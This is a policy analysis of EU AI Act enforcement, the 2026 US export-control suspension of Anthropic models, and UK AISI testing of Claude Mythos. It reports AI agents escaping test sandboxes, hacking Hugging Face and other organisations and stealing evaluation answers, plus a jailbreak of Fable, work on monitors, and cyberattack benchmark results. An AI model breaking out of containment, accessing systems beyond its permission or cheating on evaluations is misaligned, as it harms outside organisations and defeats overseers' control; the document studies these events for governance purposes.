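Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to take measures to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

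Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out an order.

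The Commission can request information or test a model without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. It must then send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the date of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the date it ends. Each request for information about that conduct restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time in court.

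In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and evidence that appears to show a breach.

### How the rules protect secrets

A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence against it. Some of that evidence may come from others, such as a rival developer or a customer that complained, and may contain their secrets. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft regulation gave third parties overly broad access to the case file, including unredacted documents, and gave the Commission too much freedom to decide what to redact. The association wanted access only for those who needed to know.

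The final text partly resolves this. The accused company gets the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings with the secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it has hired can read the whole file unredacted. They may not pass on what they read, and may use it only for the case and related proceedings. If one of them goes to work for the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, the Commission must be told. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

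The final text therefore restricts who can read the file but doesn't require those readers to justify access to each document. The Commission still decides whether information is secret. The owner has one week to object to disclosure, a period CCIA Europe had called too short. If the owner objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

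A technical expert who has read a rival's methods can't unlearn them and could use them in a new job. The expert must report the new job, which alerts the Commission to the danger, but this duty doesn't prevent the expert from taking the job.

CCIA Europe's other objections had mixed success:

| Objection to the draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Companies get only 14 days to answer preliminary findings and should have at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
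| Companies cannot formally object to an expert | They can submit reasoned observations, and the Commission can dismiss the expert if these clearly prove the objection |
| One expert can test several competitors' models | The Commission considers earlier appointments and contracts, but the rules don't forbid it |
| Experts don't have to delete information afterwards | No specific duty to delete it |
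| Companies have no say in how they transmit real-time data | The Commission may invite them to propose a method |
| The Commission can have logging turned off | It keeps this power, within the limits of what the evaluation needs |
| Interim measures go beyond the AI Act | The Commission keeps this power |

The last objection is the most serious legally. CCIA Europe argued that EU law allows interim measures against AI systems, meaning finished products, but not against the general-purpose models inside them. An implementing regulation can't create powers that the law it implements doesn't contain. If a court agreed, the Commission would lose its fastest way to stop a dangerous release. CCIA Europe also pointed out that interim measures might not work for open-source models, whose weights people may already have downloaded.

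### The agents that escaped

The Commission's powers took effect within weeks of two disclosures that gave it reason to use them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the answers.

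Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls in the breach. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (processes that run its live service) and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

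In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reports that technical details presented at a security conference in August showed many copies of the model sharing ways to break in. Küsters concludes from this that someone reading one agent's written reasoning may be able to spot an attack, but a developer running millions of agents needs a system that raises the alarm in time.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, so an outside tester who examined a few thousand would probably have found none. Faisal reports that Anthropic attributed the access to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. According to *Europe Says Its AI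 Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

### What the Commission asked, and when

Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the new powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date is consistent with a Euractiv article published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reports that the Commission confirmed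 on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies.

Most of these letters were probably about copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name these developers. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

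The safety questions covered how developers protect their models and buildings to keep people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions were about safety practice in general, so the answers would be useful even if the summer's incidents turned out to fall outside the Act.

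The Commission's own statements support late August as the date of the first round of requests, though some reports date them to October. Faisal treats 14 October as the date of sending because Virkkunen said in Dublin that day that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests. But she had told the Scientific Panel about the first requests five days earlier, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, so the Dublin speech announced requests that had already gone out.

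The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report of requests to the two companies in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises further questions that a Commission spokesperson described in November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

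Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had announced no breach or fine against either company.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

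A formal case would have to address Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute over this exemption public on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives both sides' arguments from that report.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. Scannell said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an agent into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission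 compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's reading is closer to the Act's wording. The exemption depends on what the developer was doing, and an escape doesn't turn a test into a product launch. Article 2(8) excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not accidental escapes. But the Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better. Developers have to reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, and it would be odd if they had no duty to prevent loss of control during the tests when it is most likely.

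The Commission may have an easier argument if the model was already on the market. Faisal identifies two of the Anthropic models as Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and describes only the third as an unreleased test model. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model's release, so it would not obviously protect further tests of a released one. The Commission could then argue that the developer had failed its continuing duty to assess and reduce that model's risks. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

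The exemption also affects what developers have to report. Küsters thought the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv. A company can report an incident without accepting that it had to, but the AI Office can't rely on companies to do so when a report would be more damaging.

Even the Commission's reading would leave a large gap, because it depends on effects in the EU. A breach like the one in Australia might not count if it harmed nobody in Europe. The AI Office could then learn about a containment failure only after a later escape, possibly with the same cause, had reached the EU.

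### Where the procedure is weak

The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the unit enforcing the rules for general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026. That is about one for each company that received a request. Fortune reported at the end of that month that the office was adding 38 people. The Scientific Panel can help, and the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to lead its scientific advice on testing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement by early October.

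A small staff can send questionnaires to many companies but can test only a few models closely, so the office depends on what developers say about themselves. In November, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about evaluation results and how much computing power they used.

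Developers also set much of the standard they report against. Under the code, each developer sets criteria in its framework for how much risk it will accept, then judges its models against them. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while both following their frameworks. To object, the AI Office would have to show that a company's criteria were too lax, which is much harder than showing that the company had broken them.

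The regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" but doesn't define what is appropriate. CCIA Europe wanted an interface to be the preferred method, with deeper access as a last resort. The AI Office could reply that evaluators using an interface can see what a model does in a test but not whether it recognises the test. Both positions are reasonable, and a company could dispute the point for a long time while its model remained on sale. The first access decision, and any court ruling on it, will matter more than the regulation's list of possible forms of access.

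Disclosure can also come too late. Under the code, the AI Office receives a model report around the time of release, and the Commission official's statement rules out enforcement during testing. Yet the models in the Australian and Hugging Face breaches were under the developer's internal control when they escaped.

Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the laboratories. A team there could watch tests as they happened and hear about a failure before the company had decided how to describe it. The EU would struggle to impose this on an American or Chinese company, because EU officials can't simply start working in another country, and the company's home government might object. A settlement could make agreement easier. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, either company could offer to host a team, and the Commission could use Article 93 to make the offer binding.

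## How the United States restricts foreign access

An American company that agreed to host an EU team would first have to check US export law, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. In June 2026 the US government went further and, for eighteen days, required any foreigner, anywhere, to have a licence to use two of Anthropic's models.

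### What export law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that could also serve military or intelligence purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software, and "technology", meaning information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

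Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents. A developer may therefore need a licence to show a French engineer source code that it can freely show an American colleague.

It is unclear how these rules apply to an AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights, the model's answers and remote use separately. Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers who send prompts over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect the developer's foreign employees. Some answers might also count as technology, such as those that explain how to build a controlled hacking tool. Remote use is the most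 doubtful case, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote access.

U.S. export law doesn't restrict a safety framework that the developer has published. But a confidential test transcript in which a model writes working attack code could contain controlled technology, and a foreign tester who receives the model's weights probably receives controlled technology too.

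For a short time, the regulations explicitly listed model weights. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and certain model weights. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove the entry for weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

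The November rule restricts remote access to chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is about the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. This requirement lets BIS limit the computing power that Chinese companies can rent without having to treat each customer's login as an export. The rule doesn't settle whether a foreign safety institute may use an American model.

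BIS can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter is private and takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that a letter doesn't need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that approval makes letters fast but leaves fewer officials to catch a mistake.

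### From the executive order to the ban

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

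Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and choose those partners together with the government. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

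The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention allied governments. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was widening foreign access. On the day Trump signed the order, the company announced that more organisations would get Mythos. It also offered access to the EU, whose cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to use the model. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. It put Fable, which had strong safeguards, on general sale. It limited Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect important software.

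At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person "wherever located", and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

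Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into their own tools, which pass on their staff's requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that such a company would have to know which employees were foreign and which tools could reach the model.

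The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the organisations were all American. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

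Foreign partners still had to wait for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on access for the wider group of American and international partners. A European agency could therefore still lack access even though export law no longer barred it from using the model.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick's letter of 30 June allows Commerce to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

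In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic offered designated US government partners expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and computing power for tests. Foreign governments have been asking for many of the same things. Anthropic hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but it made these commitments only to the United States.

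### Why the government acted

Lutnick's first letter gave no specific reason. Administration officials and allies later said the reason was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable that gave access to a working "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an Anthropic investor. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

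Anthropic described the same finding as minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said all the other models it tested on the exploit task could do it too, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, barring foreigners from Fable did not stop them from obtaining that exploit. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's report contained, so it doesn't establish how much a determined attacker could have got out of Fable with the same technique. The government has published no evidence on that either.

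Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. Anthropic's account therefore makes the ban harder to justify on technical grounds, unless officials relied on other evidence.

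Some observers suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But OpenAI soon faced pressure too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why the government acted so harshly in June, but it can't explain the controls on OpenAI.

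### Whether the ban was legal

The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But it applied the restriction to all non-Americans, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. A British hospital therefore needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence service. Lutnick also cited a power, not limited to particular countries, to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

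Neither provision settles whether using a model is an export. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to technology, isn't necessarily a release. A Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights or source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a company can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In this technique, called distillation, the company sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of doing this.

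The Harvard essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the translated version of a programmer's source code that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation therefore shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a release of technology either. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation copies what a model can do, which may be exactly what the government wants to protect, and doesn't require recovering the original design.

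Some lawyers thought the order was legally defensible. Rozenshtein called its legal framework at least plausible on its face, although he disliked the process's lack of standards. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* found the government's case persuasive, because an agency that fears a dangerous release has reason to stop it first and examine the technical evidence later.

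Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it on the first evening. Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had settled whether the order was lawful. An order of doubtful legality can therefore still control access, since few companies will risk criminal penalties by disobeying it.

### Control through a voluntary framework

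Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. What happened to Anthropic in June gave them good reason to believe him. The order's framework is legally voluntary, but developers have to consider Anthropic's experience when deciding whether to join.

In the same month, CNBC reported that the government was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. If the sources are right, a foreign safety institute that wants one of these models needs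 Washington's approval as well as the developer's, even when no export control applies.

The White House finalised its AI review framework by August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the biggest companies have read the framework, but that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview. Small developers who haven't seen the rules can't prepare for them. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework made public.

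Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued at the beginning of September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The complaint called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little about the framework (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

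Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

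The government claimed three exemptions for that document, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal papers such as advice given before a decision. The third is hard to apply if the document is the final framework and companies have already seen it. The classification claim may be harder to defeat, because American judges usually defer to the government on national security.

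The secrecy can also keep information from foreign regulators. If the NSA finds that a model has crossed the threshold and classifies that finding, the developer may have to redact it from the model report it gives the EU's AI Office. The office would then judge the model without knowing that the US government considered it unusually dangerous.

### Pax Silica and what allies can offer

In late June, while the controls on Fable were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain. The United States wanted Europe's help with these supplies while denying Europeans the models that depend on them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes the effort as part of a more transactional approach to alliances, in which partners have to help the United States win the AI race.

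Allies have something to bargain with. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play important roles in making advanced chips, and export controls on frontier AI would not work for long without them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But the EU joined the supply agreement without first getting reliable access to Mythos, so it either valued the agreement for other reasons or expected access to follow. There is no public evidence that the two sides agreed to exchange EU participation for access.

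A European Commission spokesperson said in early July that the EU wanted more talks with Anthropic about Mythos but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to help set the controls, so that countries would apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

Allies that bargain for access to a model won't necessarily get the developer's internal test results with it. They could ask for both, but a government worried about cyberattacks will probably ask for the model first.

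### The case for restricting access

Models that find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. According to Anthropic's account, which RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect protection against jailbreaks is probably impossible for now. Someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak for some model, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

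A government that learns attackers can misuse an AI model needs to be able to cut off access within hours. It can restore access later, but it can't take back what attackers have already learned from the model. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The risk of theft is a better reason to restrict access to a model's weights than to restrict access through an interface. A spy could steal the weights from a foreign tester who holds a copy, and the developer would never get them back. A tester using an interface can't give the weights away, and the developer can watch for the huge number of queries that distillation requires.

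Nationality is a poor way to sort users in either case. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and most foreigners have no interest in attacking anyone. A blanket ban on foreigners makes more sense as a stopgap while nobody knows how serious a flaw is. It becomes harder to defend the longer the government has had to distinguish allies from adversaries.

### The case against

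Restrictions also take tools away from people who protect computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives told the administration the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". ENISA lost its promised access within days of Anthropic's offer. The ban lasted eighteen days, which was probably too short to weaken European defences much, but a longer one would leave known kinds of flaws unpatched in systems that Americans also use.

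A ban on foreigners can also remove outside scrutiny. Britain's AISI was one of the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before its release. Under the June letter, it would have needed a licence to test them again while they were in dispute. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. Rozenshtein points out that a rule against foreign nationals can also exclude some of the researchers on a developer's own staff who are best able to fix the flaw.

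Countries that can't rely on American models may turn to others. RUSI points to Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and to a group of companies in Britain that plan a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable does. The closer Chinese models come to matching Fable, the less an American ban achieves and the more customers American companies lose because of it.

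The ban probably strengthened this trend more than it started it. RUSI also mentions an EU plan for technological sovereignty, but officials would have needed far longer than a few weeks in June to prepare it. Frontier models are so expensive to build that many governments that talk about independence will keep buying American ones.

Moving to Chinese models could make some testing easier, since many have open weights. But if a foreign institute found something dangerous, the developer couldn't switch off copies that people had already downloaded.

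### If the EU orders what the United States forbids

A hypothetical case shows how EU and American law could conflict. An American company with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros sells a model to Europeans through an interface and makes a profit of 300 million euros a year from it in the EU. The AI Office fears that the model could help hackers and orders the company to let the Office's experts examine the model's internal workings with the safeguards off. The US Commerce Department then sends the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign person that kind of access, though ordinary customers may keep using the model.

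The case assumes a partial ban because a total ban would cause less conflict. Under a ban like the one in June, the company would already have withdrawn the model from Europe. The AI Office could still investigate what happened while the model was on sale, but would have less reason to test it urgently.

How strong the American claim is depends on what the EU orders:

| Access the EU orders | Likely strength of the US claim that it is an export |
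|---|---|
| Prompts through an interface | Weak, because BIS has traditionally treated remote use as a service |
| Prompts with safeguards off | Uncertain, because the answers are more likely to contain controlled information |
| Inspection of the model's internal values | Stronger, because the tester sees part of the technology |
| Source code | Strong, because the deemed-export rule names it |
| A copy of the weights | Strong, because the weights are the technology |

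The American claim is therefore strongest against the deepest access, which the AI Office would want when it doubts what an interface can show.

The company's easiest option is to apply for a licence that names the AI Office's experts. Commerce approved named users on 26 June, so it could grant the licence quickly, but it could also delay or ask the EU for something in return. In the meantime, the company would have to persuade the AI Office to extend its deadline.

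The company could also ask the Commission to appoint a US citizen as an outside expert, who could examine the model at the company's American offices. The expert could probably send scores and general conclusions to Brussels, but not attack code that the model had written. The Commerce Department might still object that anyone working for the Commission is acting for a foreign body. The AI Office would also have to rely on a report without seeing its most sensitive evidence.

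If neither plan works, the company can offer documents and ordinary interface access but refuse the rest. The Commission could then fine it up to 600 million euros. The company would argue that American law left it no choice, which might reduce the fine. The Commission could also restrict the model's sale in the EU, which could cost the company up to 300 million euros a year in profit.

Withdrawing the model voluntarily would cost the same 300 million a year, so after two years the company would have lost as much as the largest possible fine. Withdrawal wouldn't end an investigation into past sales or protect Europeans from a hacker who used the model from somewhere else.

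Obeying the EU would be the most dangerous choice for the company's managers. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Because the EU would fine the company rather than imprison its managers, most managers would follow the American order, even if the European fine were far larger.

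An AI developer could go to court to challenge a Commerce Department letter restricting foreign access, as Microsoft has promised to do if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The lawsuit would be slow, and the developer would have to obey the letter until a judge suspended it. The developer would have a better chance of winning if the letter restricted an interface than if it restricted weights.

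The two governments could settle the matter much faster than a court could, since Commerce would only have to add the AI Office to a list of approved users. But the German Marshall Fund notes that the two governments have no dedicated forum for such disputes, and that international export-control groups decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly for AI. It proposes a transatlantic working group. Without one, the company would have to negotiate with each government separately while the AI Office's deadline approached.

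## How allied governments test American models

American developers voluntarily let Britain examine their models. The British government set up its testing institute, AISI, in 2023 as a research body that can't fine companies or demand models. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In September 2026 the White House interrupted this arrangement with a request to two companies.

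### How a voluntary test works

Testing depends on an understanding between the institute and the developer. AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. Such a memorandum usually records what both sides intend to do, so the institute generally can't sue a developer that changes its mind.

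The access a developer has to provide depends on what the institute wants to find out. To measure hacking ability, testers connect the model to software tools and a practice network and see how far it gets. To study alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended, AISI has used unreleased versions, including an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. AISI also tests safeguards by attacking them. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in July it described tests of the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their models. Customers never see those monitors, so an outsider needs the company's help to test them.

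People who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have studied how far this practice can work for AI safeguards.

The public gets summaries. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can about their purpose and methods but withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, along with details of jailbreaks. Publishing that material would help attackers and could also make the test unreliable, because a model trained on the questions will score too well.

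Other governments' agreements with Britain determine what they receive from it. The agreement with the United States covers access to models as well as research. AISI's May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers good practice in evaluation and sharing research findings. Australia can therefore learn from Britain how to test a model but may still have to ask the developer for access to it.

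### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested how well the first Mythos model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI gave each model five runs at the harder challenges, with up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

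These challenges test single skills, but a real attack combines many, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

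The attempts were uneven. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. But an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would produce at least one takeover about 83% of the time.

That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders to notice them, lacked common defensive tools, and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The result may also understate what an attacker with more money could do, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos was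 still improving with larger token budgets at that point.

Mythos failed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it can attack the industrial part.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the nine successes fell at random among the two versions' twenty attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence because no model had completed it before.

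AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend.

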